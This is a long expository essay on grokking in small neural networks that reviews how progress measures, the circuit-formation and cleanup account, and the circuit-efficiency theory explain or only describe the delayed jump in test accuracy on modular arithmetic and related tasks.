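# Do progress measures explain the delay in grokking, or only describe it?

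## Grokking, progress measures, and what explaining a delay requires

Grokking is a late jump in a neural network's test performance. The network gets its training examples right early on, keeps getting new examples of the same task wrong for a long time, and then starts to get those right too, with no change to the data or the training procedure. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the effect in *Grokking*, using small networks trained on tables of arithmetic. According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a researcher discovered it by accident after leaving for vacation without stopping a training run. The effect is easy to miss because people usually stop training once performance on held-out examples stops improving, and for most of a grokking run it doesn't improve.

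Since then, researchers have worked out the algorithm that some of these networks use once trained, and have checked saved checkpoints to see when it appeared. The algorithm develops gradually, while test accuracy is still flat. Quantities that track this development are called progress measures. It is harder to establish whether they explain why the jump in test accuracy comes so late or only record its approach in more detail, because several other accounts of the delay fit the same curves.

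### The task and the terms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these in many small steps to lower the loss, which is high when the network gives the right answers little probability and close to zero when it gives them almost all of it. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of examples for which the network gives the right answer the highest probability. Researchers compute both on two sets of examples. They use the training set to adjust the weights, and the test set, which Power and colleagues call the validation set, only to check whether what the network has learnt carries over to new examples.

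The standard task is addition modulo a prime number. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) compares it to addition on a clock face, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. With 113 in place of 12, the sum of 100 and 20 is 7, because 120 exceeds 113 by 7. There are 12,769 such sums (113 × 113). In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a small relative of the networks behind language models) on 30 per cent of them, roughly 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Each number reaches the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 7 comes after 6. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, because the network sees part of a table and has to fill in the rest. It can get the entries it sees right by storing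 them, but that doesn't help with the missing ones, where a guess is right about once in 113 tries.

Power and colleagues' best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, but the network showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000, and validation accuracy took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so by this finer measure the network was getting worse on unseen examples for much of the delay. The delay is shorter in Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition runs, where test accuracy rises to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 steps, each a full pass through the training data.

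The weight norm is the overall size of the parameters: square every weight, add up the squares and take the square root. Weight decay is a rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step, on top of whatever change the loss calls for. In its simplest form,

new weight = (1 − λ) × old weight − η × gradient,

where the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and λ is the rate of shrinkage. In Nanda and colleagues' settings the shrinkage comes to a tenth of a per cent per step. A weight that did nothing to lower the loss would lose half its size in about 700 steps, and a weight keeps its size only where the gradient keeps rebuilding it.

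A circuit is a part of the network's computation that does one identifiable job. The generalising circuit for modular addition turns each number into a rotation around a circle and adds the rotations, which works for any pair of numbers. A memorising circuit gives correct answers only on the training pairs. A network can contain both circuits at once, and both then contribute to its output.

### One delay, three questions

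The delay is the step at which the network generalises minus the step at which it fits its training set. Both steps need an accuracy threshold, and the 99 per cent used by Power and colleagues is a natural one. A delay can shrink for two unrelated reasons, because the network may generalise sooner or take longer to fit. On a task with permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that nearly all the variation in the delay came from the time to generalise. When the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Compounded over five points, that makes the time to generalise five to eight times as long. The time to fit stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, tended to fall as the training set shrank. With much larger training sets, the two accuracy curves ran close together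 and there was hardly any delay.

Explaining the delay in grokking means answering three questions. Why does the generalising solution take so long to form? Why does the network fit the training set before that solution has formed? And why does test accuracy then jump instead of rising gradually? The answers may differ, and experiments show that the phenomena can occur separately.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task in which the label of a string of binary digits depends on whether an odd or even number of the digits in a few hidden positions are 1. The network might have to discover, for example, which three of fifty positions matter. In the main experiments every step used fresh examples, so there was no fixed training set to memorise, yet the error still stayed flat for a long time and then fell sharply. For a simplified network,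 they proved that as the strings get longer, the error stays at 49 per cent or more for almost all of the time before success, when random guessing would give 50 per cent. A solution can therefore form slowly and performance improve suddenly even when there is no memorised solution to remove. When they limited the number of examples and added weight decay, they got grokking proper, in which the network overfitted first and its error on unseen examples fell later.

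Generalisation can also jump without a delay beforehand. *Grokking, memorization, and generalization* is a public discussion between two researchers, Kaarel and Dmitry. Dmitry reports modular-addition experiments in which, for most of the network designs he and a colleague tried, generalisation improved rapidly long before training accuracy passed 50 per cent. He finds the jump itself close to self-evident. While a circuit is mostly noise, the gradient has no consistent direction in which to strengthen it. Once the circuit is partly formed, strengthening it lowers the loss on many examples together, so it grows faster and faster until it is complete. He is puzzled, however, that generalisation comes after memorisation. Dmitry uses "grokking" for any sudden improvement in generalisation, whereas Kaarel keeps to the definition of Power and colleagues, in which the network has already fitted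 its training data. Only the latter definition requires a delay.

Explanations of why memorisation comes before generalisation are so far mostly sketches. Pearce and colleagues mention the theory that a training set admits many more memorising solutions than generalising ones, so training is likely to reach a memorising one first. Dmitry's explanation is that each memorised example is a very small circuit that forms quickly, whereas a generalising circuit has many parts that do little good until they fit together. Either could be right without explaining the length of the delay. Similarly, a good account of why test accuracy jumps at the end may not explain why the network needed thousands of steps to get to that point.

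### Two definitions of a progress measure

Barak and colleagues introduced hidden progress, the idea that something in the weights approaches the solution all along, to make sense of the flat stretch in their own runs. Two observations count against the alternative that training wanders at random until it happens on the right digits. Random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any particular later one, yet they saw no successes near the start across a million trials. Runs that began from the same initial weights also finished at similar times, even when they drew different examples.

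They called a quantity of this kind a progress measure, meaning a single number, computed from the current state of training, that is "predictive of the time to successful convergence". One of theirs is the greatest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value, which climbs while the error is still flat. They chose it because movement away from the starting weights gives a rough estimate of the initial gradient. In a related setting, they had proved that this gradient differs slightly between the relevant and irrelevant digits, and that training can amplify the difference.

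Nanda and colleagues adopted the term and added a causal requirement. In their introduction, they cite Barak and colleagues and define hidden progress measures as metrics that "precede and are causally linked to the phase transition" (the sudden change in behaviour) and that vary more smoothly than it does. Barak and colleagues had asked only for prediction, and when Nanda and colleagues describe that work in their literature review, they mention only smoothness and precedence. They also derive their measures differently, starting from the algorithm they found in the finished network. At each earlier stage, they compute how well the network does with only that algorithm's part of its output (restricted loss) and how well it does without that part (excluded loss).

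A plotted curve can show that a quantity changes earlier and more smoothly than test accuracy, but not that it helps cause the jump in accuracy. The number of elapsed training steps also rises smoothly before every jump, yet it doesn't explain why the jump happens. A more plausible candidate, such as the falling weight norm, might drive the change or might be another effect of whatever does.

The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes explaining how a system's parts produce its behavior from explaining how the system came to be that way. This distinction is a further complication for measures that researchers derive from a finished mechanism. Nanda and colleagues have strong evidence for the first kind of explanation. When they remove the key frequencies, the handful of wave frequencies that the algorithm uses, from the trained network's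 output, its performance collapses, and when they remove everything else, its performance improves slightly. These results settle a good deal about how the network adds, but an experiment on the finished network cannot by itself explain why the network took 10,000 steps to start adding.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, makes the same point about induction heads, components of language models that continue a repeated sequence. Disabling such a head in a trained model shows that the model needs it at that moment, but not that the formation of these heads caused the ability to appear. To show that, the researchers who studied them had to intervene on how the heads form. They altered the architecture so that the heads could form more easily, and in deeper models the sudden improvement came earlier.

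### Four tests for an explanation

A progress measure could predict generalisation without causing it, just as a barometer reliably predicts a storm. Falling air pressure both lowers the barometer's needle and brings the storm, but the needle has no influence on the storm. Philosophers of science have studied how a cause, such as the air pressure, differs from a mere predictor, such as the needle, and their work suggests four tests for any proposed explanation of the delay.

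The most direct test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the delay changes. For Woodward (2000), an explanatory relationship is one that somebody could in principle use for manipulation and control. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand does not bring rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes two ways such a test can fail. An experimenter who sets the needle according to the air pressure preserves its correlation with rain, and so cannot tell whether the needle affects the rain. A doctor who gives patients a useless drug may see them recover through the placebo effect. The entry therefore requires a "surgical" change, one that can affect the outcome only through the factor under test.

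Weight decay shows how hard this is in a training run. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand small networks on a parity task with different settings. With too little weight decay, the network only memorised. With more, it memorised and then generalised. With more still, training and test loss fell together, so there was no delay, and with too much the network learnt nothing. Weight decay therefore affects the delay in this task, but it acts on every weight. It weakens the memorising circuit and limits how fast the generalising circuit can grow. It can also slow the fitting of the training set, which shortens the delay by making memorisation happen later. The sweep alone cannot show which of these effects changed the delay.

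A barometer can predict a storm without explaining it, so predicting when grokking will happen is not enough to explain the delay. Carl Craver gives other examples in *When mechanistic models explain*. One can predict sunrise from a rooster's daily rhythm, or the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits from a formula that gives no hint of why they take those values. Prediction is still a useful test here because so many measures of training fail it. Nanda and colleagues can compute restricted loss only once they know which frequencies the finished network uses, and they find those by examining the network after it has generalised. They concede that they have no general criterion for predicting when the jump will come. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes lead to changes in behaviour is retrospective in this way. To pass the test, an account would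 have to use the settings of a run (the modulus, the share of data, the weight decay, the learning rate) to calculate the expected number of steps to generalisation before the run starts. An obvious result to try to predict is the steep dependence on data that Power and colleagues measured.

An explanation should also apply beyond the conditions in which the effect was first noticed. Woodward (1997) says it should answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Craver, whose main example is the electrical impulse in nerve cells, asks when the phenomenon fails to occur, how it varies with its background conditions, and what it does in circumstances that would never arise naturally. For example, someone who understands the nerve impulse can say why a toxin that blocks sodium channels abolishes it.

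The evidence conflicts on whether grokking requires regularisation, meaning methods that discourage overfitting. Nanda and colleagues report that their networks do not grok on modular arithmetic without weight decay or another form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues deliberately used no weight decay in their million-step run, to show how late generalisation can begin. Dmitry also calls it a myth that modular addition needs explicit regularisation, although he disagrees partly because he uses the word "grokking" more broadly. Anyone who explains the delay by weight decay has to find something else that has the same effect in those runs, or accept that more than one process can produce the same curves. Kaarel raises the second possibility, which would mean that the delay has no single explanation.

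The remaining requirement is to compare an account with its rivals. Craver separates models of how a mechanism might possibly work from models of how it actually works, and notes that two models of the first kind can agree completely under normal conditions and diverge only under abnormal ones. In grokking, the normal conditions are early fitting of the training data, a long plateau in test accuracy and then a sudden rise. Every serious account starts from these standard curves and reproduces them, so matching them is weak evidence for any one account. Evidence is more useful when it fits one account and would be surprising on another.

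### The accounts in competition

Nanda and colleagues infer from their measures that the generalising circuit grows during the plateau, while the memorised solution is still in place, and that test accuracy jumps when weight decay removes the memorised solution. They call these phases circuit formation and cleanup. There are four other proposed explanations for some or all of this delay.

On the circuit-efficiency account, the closest relative of cleanup, the generalising circuit needs a smaller weight norm than the memorising circuit to produce equally large outputs, so weight decay slowly shifts the network from the memorising circuit to the generalising one. On the representation account, the delay is the time the network needs to arrange its internal codes for the symbols into a structure that suits the task, such as a circle for modular addition. On the lazy-to-rich account, the network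 first fits the training set much as a linear model with fixed features would, and generalises only when its features begin to change. On the slingshot account, instabilities in the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, make the last layer grow and the loss spike late in training, and these changes move the network towards a solution that generalises. Some of these accounts are compatible with one another, and they do not all address the same one of the three questions.

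Barez and colleagues present cleanup as the accepted description. They write that the model still relies on memorisation while the generalising circuit develops, and that its ability to generalise jumps once the generalising mechanism dominates and the competing memorising mechanisms are gone. They then describe the sharp change in test accuracy as corresponding to a shift from the memorising solution to the completed circuit, "followed by removal of the memorising components". They reserve the word "explained" for circuit efficiency, which they credit with predictions that experiments later confirmed. They add that researchers can induce or eliminate grokking by controlling the size of the initial weights. Their passage on grokking does not mention lazy training or slingshots.

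Their two descriptions of cleanup do not quite agree. The first puts the removal before the jump in test accuracy, while the second could be read as putting it after. The order matters for a causal account because a removal that happened after test accuracy rose could not have caused the rise. Nanda and colleagues themselves place the jump within the cleanup phase, while the removal is still under way.

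## Measurements inside training runs: the circuit-formation and cleanup account

Nanda and colleagues worked out how one trained network adds, which let them divide training into phases. Their one-layer transformer turns each of its two input numbers into an embedding, a list of 128 values. Four attention heads combine the embeddings, 512 neurons process the result, and a final matrix turns the neurons' activity into 113 scores, or logits, one for each possible answer. The network outputs the answer with the highest logit. The researchers trained it for 40,000 steps with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, using a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight-decay setting of 1.

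### How the trained network adds

For a handful of frequencies, the embedding of a number encodes its position on a circle. At frequency k, the number a lies k × a steps around a circle of 113 steps. For example, when k is 14, the number 100 lies at step 44, because 14 × 100 is 1,400, which is twelve full turns and 44 steps. Likewise, 20 lies at step 54. The two positions add up to 98, which is the position of 7 because 14 × 7 = 98, and 7 is the correct answer to 100 + 20 modulo 113.

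The embedding holds each position as the cosine and sine of an angle. The angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/113. To add two angles in this form, the attention heads and neurons multiply the stored values together, following the standard trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For every candidate answer c, the final matrix then computes

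cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single frequency separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. At k = 14, the wrong answer 15 lies at step 97, next to the right answer, 7, and its cosine is 0.998. At k = 35, 7 and 15 lie almost opposite each other, and the cosine for 15 is −0.990. The network adds up the cosines for several frequencies, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more runs with different random seeds ended up with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from run to run.

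### Evidence that the network relies on this algorithm

Wave patterns in the weights suggest such an algorithm, but they could be a by-product of something else. Nanda and colleagues therefore used ablation, removing or replacing parts of the trained network and measuring the loss again. The intact network had a test loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Replacing its logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines lowered the loss to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Ten directions in the neurons' activity carry the cosines and sines of the key frequencies to the output. Removing those ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. Keeping only those ten halved the intact network's loss. In the four other runs, deleting the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting everything else cut it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

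The fit is a little looser for single neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula involving just one frequency, and replacing their activity with the formula raises the loss by 3 per cent. The network does better without the part of its output that the algorithm doesn't account for, so something other than the algorithm still does slight harm even after 40,000 steps.

The number of frequencies a network needs depends on how it was trained. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports ablations on addition modulo 31, where there are only 15 distinct frequencies. Networks trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, needed 6.7 of them on average to recover 95 per cent of their test accuracy, and networks trained with a different learning rule needed 9.3. In the second group, the division between key frequencies and the rest is largely the researcher's choice, so any measure that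 relies on this division also depends largely on that choice.

### From ablations to progress measures

Researchers turn the ablations on the finished network into progress measures by repeating them on earlier training checkpoints. For each candidate answer, the logits on all 12,769 input pairs form a 113 × 113 table, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves. To compute restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues keep the constant term and the 20 waves that belong to the five key frequencies, set the other waves to zero and measure the resulting loss. To compute excluded loss, they remove only the key frequencies and measure the loss on just the training pairs. They assume that the memorised solution is spread thinly over all the waves, so removing a few hardly affects it.

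They also track how unevenly the weights are distributed over the frequencies, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality in economics. It is 0 if every frequency has an equal share and close to 1 if a few have nearly everything. They compute it for the embedding matrix and for the matrix that maps neurons to logits.

| Quantity | Memorisation (to step 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
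|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls with training loss | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and more steeply during cleanup.

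The middle column matters most. Training loss hardly changes during circuit formation, but the way the network achieves it does. Excluded loss rises, which means the network relies increasingly on the key frequencies for pairs it already gets right. Restricted loss falls while test loss doesn't, so removing all but the key frequencies from a checkpoint late in this phase would give better answers on unseen pairs than the full network does. By then the network contains a usable part of the right computation, but the rest of its output masks it.

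The deletion is causal evidence of a kind, because it intervenes on the checkpoint and improves the answers. It also counts against random search as an explanation of grokking. Nanda and colleagues go further with the cleanup account, arguing that once the circuit is complete, the memorised solution takes more weight than its benefit justifies, so weight decay removes it.

### The same kind of measurement on permutations and parity

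Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, repeated the analysis on the permutation task that Power and colleagues had used to measure the effect of data. The network is given two of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects and must predict the result of doing one after the other. It learns to represent each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and gives the highest score to the candidate whose matrix matches the product. The circle in modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of the plane. In the main run, the network used two families of matrices. One is a sign, +1 or −1, which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other has a different 4 × 4 matrix for each of the 120 rearrangements.

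Chughtai and colleagues defined restricted and excluded loss by keeping or deleting these matrices in the neurons' activity, and found the same three phases on a longer timescale. Memorisation lasted until about step 2,000, circuit formation until 87,000 and cleanup until 120,000. The sum of squared weights peaked at the end of memorisation and fell from then on. In a second run, the network grokked twice. Test loss dropped, stayed level while the network learnt another family of matrices around step 100,000, and then dropped again.

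The timing looks different on sparse parity, where the label depends on a few hidden digits. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples, with three relevant digits out of 40. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of neurons that could reproduce all the network's predictions, discarding neurons with small incoming weights first. This set shrank by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped. Across five runs, it ended with six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. The textbook way of computing the parity of three digits takes eight neurons, and the paper gives a variant that takes six.

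Merrill and colleagues then traced those final neurons back through training. For most of the run, their weights were on average about as large as those of the other neurons. Shortly before test accuracy jumped, their weights started to grow quickly while the others decayed. So there was no long period in which a visibly stronger circuit coexisted with the memorised one.

They also question whether the early network only memorises. When they trained a transformer on modular addition, its test accuracy before grokking was above chance. It matched the share of unseen pairs that the network could answer by swapping the order of a training pair, such as 20 + 100 for 100 + 20. On modular division, where swapping changes the answer, accuracy before grokking was near zero. A circuit labelled as memorising may therefore also generalise slightly.

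### Does removing the memorised solution cause the jump?

At around step 9,400 in the modular-addition run, test loss starts to drop, the weights start to shrink faster and the Gini coefficient starts to climb steeply. Because these changes begin together, their order doesn't show which of them drives the others. Weight decay may be clearing away the memorised solution and so raising test accuracy, or a circuit may have become strong enough to outweigh the rest of the output, making the rest unnecessary, and weight decay then removes it.

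Restricted loss gives some support to the second reading. It is still falling during cleanup, so the part of the output that belongs to the key frequencies is still improving while the test loss drops. A given answer depends on whether the generalising circuit's contribution to the right logit outweighs the interference from everything else, so it can change because the contribution grows or because the interference shrinks. Barak and colleagues trained on parity with fresh examples, which left nothing to clean away, and the loss began to fall only once the weights on the relevant digits had grown larger than all the weights on the irrelevant ones.

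Excluded loss raises a further difficulty because it levels off during cleanup. If the network were still losing a working memorised solution, its performance on the training pairs, with the key frequencies removed from the output, should keep getting worse. By that measure, the rest of the output had already lost most of its use for the training pairs when cleanup began. Weight decay may instead be removing leftover weights that disturb the answers on unseen pairs. On the permutation task, however, Chughtai and colleagues found that excluded loss kept rising through cleanup, as expected under the original account. The two runs may differ in how far the memorised solution had decayed by the time the jump came.

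### Frequencies chosen with hindsight

Merrill and colleagues picked their neurons from the finished network, just as Nanda and colleagues picked their key frequencies. Anyone who traces components that ended up large back through training is bound to see them grow at some point. The method shows when those components grew, but not whether others were growing alongside them at step 3,000, or whether an observer at that step could have known which would end up large.

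Nanda and colleagues partly address the problem of hindsight for excluded loss in a footnote. They computed the loss after deleting each of the 56 distinct frequencies in turn and took the largest value, which requires no knowledge of the final network. The resulting plots were broadly similar, so the early rise in excluded loss is unlikely to be a product of hindsight. Barak and colleagues had less need for such a check because their task defines which digits are relevant. They also make modest claims for their measures, which they used mainly as further evidence against random search. They point out that trivial progress measures exist. For example, if an algorithm tries every possible solution in a fixed order, the number of attempts so far predicts how long it still has to run.

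It would be better still to know the winning frequencies from the start. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close to this for a two-layer network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. In their analysis, frequencies compete inside each neuron, and the winner is the one that starts out largest and whose waves in the neuron's input and output weights start closest to their alignment in a trained neuron. For a simplified version of training, they proved that this frequency grows exponentially faster than the others. One could then predict from the starting weights which frequency will win in a neuron.

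But that result is about which frequency becomes dominant, and in most of their experiments He and colleagues trained on the complete addition table, which leaves no unseen pairs and so no delay. For grokking itself, they describe memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay prunes the remaining noise and refines the waves. This is close to Nanda and colleagues' account, and weight decay has the same role in both.

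Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, use the Fourier fraction instead of key frequencies. This is the share of the variation in the neurons' activity that depends only on the sum a + b. In 20 runs on addition modulo 31 with an unusual optimiser, they followed a stretch of 7,500 steps in which training accuracy stayed perfect, test accuracy climbed from zero to above 90 per cent, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. As they note, the fraction can rise because the structured part of the activity grows or because the remainder shrinks, so it can't on its own distinguish circuit formation from cleanup.

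Their second measurement is more informative. At each checkpoint they fitted a fresh output layer to the neurons' activity, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the unseen ones. The fresh layer reached 90 per cent accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network did. In these runs, at least, part of the delay came after the neurons carried enough information to generalise, while the network's own output layer was not yet using it. This matches the gap that Nanda and colleagues found between restricted and test loss, and the measurement can be made without the final network or its frequencies.

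### What the weight-decay runs add

Nanda and colleagues mainly cite the fall in the sum of squared weights as evidence that weight decay plays a role within a run. They say that the completed circuit solves the task with less weight than memorisation does. But the sum covers the whole network, so it shows only that the total fell as the circuit replaced memorisation, not how much weight each solution uses.

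Comparing runs with different settings gives stronger evidence. In a typical run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the generalising circuit did not form. So weight decay mattered well before cleanup. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the account, in which the circuit grows on its own and weight decay matters only for cleanup. Comparing runs with and without weight decay therefore can't isolate the effect of cleanup, because weight decay affects both circuit formation and cleanup.

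Nanda and colleagues write, in both the text and a plot caption, that weaker weight decay slows grokking. But the average times they give for intermediate settings show the reverse, with grokking taking about 3,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.3, between 5,000 and 10,000 at 1, and 20,000 at 3. The first and last numbers were probably swapped. The direction of the effect is safe to use because the text and caption both state it, but these figures aren't reliable enough to establish its size.

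Nanda and colleagues also tried regularising the network with dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, and with a penalty on the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights. With 20 or 50 per cent dropout, all three runs grokked. With the penalty, none did, although it pushes weights towards zero, as weight decay does. They suspect that the penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the Fourier algorithm needs many. The dropout networks ended with a Gini coefficient of 0.19 to 0.26 for the embedding, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the networks trained with weight decay. A network can therefore grok without ending up with the sparse weights that marked cleanup in the main run, and the Gini coefficient seems to reflect the effect of weight decay as much as generalisation.

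The amount of data also had a large effect. With modulus 113, networks trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs had not generalised after 40,000 steps, those trained on 30 to 50 per cent grokked, and those trained on 60 per cent or more generalised immediately. All of them fitted their training data at about the same speed. With modulus 53, networks never generalised at the usual weight decay of 1, but grokked at a weight decay of 5. With modulus 401, where 30 per cent of the table is about 48,000 pairs, networks generalised immediately at every weight decay tried.

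In an appendix labelled as speculation, Nanda and colleagues suggest a reason. Memorising takes more weight with every extra example, while the general algorithm takes the same amount however many there are, so beyond some number of examples the algorithm needs less weight. A table for modulus 53 has fewer pairs to memorise, so it would take stronger weight decay to favour the algorithm. The idea fits all of these runs, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The later circuit-efficiency account includes predictions based on it.

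One observation by Chughtai and colleagues fits this account less well. In 50 runs on the permutation task, networks learned one family of 4 × 4 matrices less often than another, even though the less common family performs better for the same weight norm. If weight decay simply selected the most efficient circuit, that family should have been the more common one. Efficiency may determine whether a general solution beats memorisation without determining which general solution forms.

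### Which part of the delay the measures account for

The main modular-addition run had memorised its training pairs by step 1,400 and reached nearly full test accuracy at around step 10,000. Circuit formation took up 8,000 of the roughly 8,600 steps in between. So even if the removal of the memorised solution fully explains why test accuracy jumps, most of the delay comes before the cleanup phase, when Nanda and colleagues say that removal happens.

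The delay can be divided more finely in the permutation task. The sign appeared in the network's output at around step 250, before memorisation was complete, but it can't solve the task alone. The 4 × 4 matrices appeared only at around step 50,000, and rather abruptly. The network therefore took almost 48,000 steps after memorising to form the component it needed. It then took another 37,000 steps to put that component to use, with test loss flat until cleanup began.

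These measurements come closer to explaining why test accuracy jumps than to answering the other two questions about the delay. A network can contain a general solution while other contributions to its output outweigh it. Once the general solution outweighs them, accuracy on unseen examples can change quickly even though the underlying quantities change smoothly. Restricted loss and the refitted output layer both support this. It is still unclear whether the shift happens mainly because weight decay removes the interference or because the circuit itself keeps growing.

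The measures explain little about why the network fits its training data first. Memorisation is complete before most of them start to change, and Nanda and colleagues only suggest that something about training makes the general solution harder to reach. The measures show when that solution forms, but not why it takes so long. All five modular-addition runs used the same weight decay and the same share of the data, and all finished memorising at around step 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each. Something that varied with the random seed made some delays longer than others, and neither restricted nor excluded loss identifies it.

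## Predictions made in advance: circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) built a theory on Nanda and colleagues' suggestion that only memorising takes more weight as the training set grows. They used it to predict two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported, and then looked for them. This is stronger evidence than reproducing familiar training curves. However, most of it concerns which solution a network ends up with, and much less concerns how long the network takes to get there.

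### Efficiency and the three ingredients

A network that gets every training example right can still lower its training loss by enlarging its logits. Suppose the logit for the right answer exceeds each of the 112 others by 5. The network then gives the right answer a probability of 57 per cent. If all the logits double, the gap becomes 10 and the probability rises to 99.5 per cent, although accuracy was perfect in both cases. Larger logits normally require larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues write the total as

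total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (weight norm)²,

where α is the strength of weight decay. Training settles where the gain from larger logits no longer covers their cost in norm.

Circuit efficiency is the size of the logits that a circuit produces for a given parameter norm. If two circuits both fit the training data, the prediction loss depends only on their combined logits, but the norm penalty also depends on how much each circuit contributes. Increasing the more efficient circuit's share of the logits leaves the training predictions unchanged and reduces the penalty. Gradient descent can therefore still reduce the total loss by changing the network after training accuracy reaches 100 per cent.

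Varma and colleagues argue that grokking occurs when a task has both a memorising and a generalising circuit, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. They propose that the network memorises first because the generalising circuit is slower to learn, and eventually switches because that circuit is more efficient.

### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking, Varma and colleagues simulated a "network" made of two fixed lookup tables, one generalising and one memorising. Both give the right answer on every training input. On test inputs, the generalising table is right and the memorising table is confidently wrong. The logits are a weighted sum of the two tables' outputs, and training changes only the weights.

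Each weight is the product of two subweights, w = u × v, whose starting values control the speed of learning. The gradient for u is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to u. Both tables start with u = 0, but the memorising table starts with v = 1 and the generalising table with v = 0.005. The first training step therefore moves the memorising table's u 200 times as far. Its v is also 200 times as large, so its weight after that step is 40,000 times as large. The generalising table's weight grows faster as it gets larger, so it stays tiny for a long time and then rises quickly.

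Each table also has a norm cost P, the parameter norm it needs at a weight of 1. The researchers ran three versions:

| Version | P, generalising | P, memorising | Starting v, generalising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | test loss falls late |
| Generalising table less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | test loss stays high |
| Both tables equally fast | 1 | 2 | 1 | test loss falls with training loss |

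In the first version, the generalising weight started to grow noticeably around step 2,500. It then replaced the memorising weight, and the total norm fell.

Varma and colleagues also proved what the best final mixture of circuits is. It depends on a number κ, defined so that multiplying a circuit's output by w multiplies its norm by w to the power 1/κ. When κ is 2 or more, all the weight should go to the most efficient circuit. When κ is below 2, every circuit should get some weight, in proportion to P to the power −2κ/(2 − κ). The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3, so a generalising table with half the norm cost should end up with eight times the weight. This ratio does not depend on the strength of weight decay, α.

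The simulation shows that the ingredients can produce a delay, but Varma and colleagues don't offer it as a quantitative model of real runs. The delay comes from the starting value of 0.005, which they chose to make one table slow. The simulation doesn't explain why a real generalising circuit would be slow.

### Why there should be a critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues still have to explain why the generalising circuit is more efficient. They compare a network trained on a dataset with one trained on the same dataset plus one more example. The second network can't be more efficient on average, because then it would also have been the better solution for the smaller dataset. The first network can stay as it is if it already answers the new example correctly, but otherwise its norm has to increase to fit the example.

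A generalising circuit is always in the first position, so its norm cost should not depend on the number of training examples, D. A memorising circuit is nearly always in the second, so its norm cost should rise with D. With a handful of examples, memorising is presumably cheaper. Somewhere above that, the two costs are equal:

norm cost of memorising D_crit examples = norm cost of generalising.

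A network should grok when its dataset is much larger than the critical dataset size, D_crit, because weight decay then favours the generalising circuit. It should not grok when the dataset is much smaller than D_crit, since weight decay then favours memorising. The strength of weight decay should not affect D_crit, because it multiplies the penalties on both circuits equally, though it may well affect training time.

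Varma and colleagues' theory implies that the strength of weight decay should not change which circuit a network ends up using. This is hard to reconcile with Nanda and colleagues' networks for modulus 53, which grokked only under stronger weight decay. The result is consistent with the theory if the networks with weaker weight decay would have generalised with more training.

### Four predictions and their results

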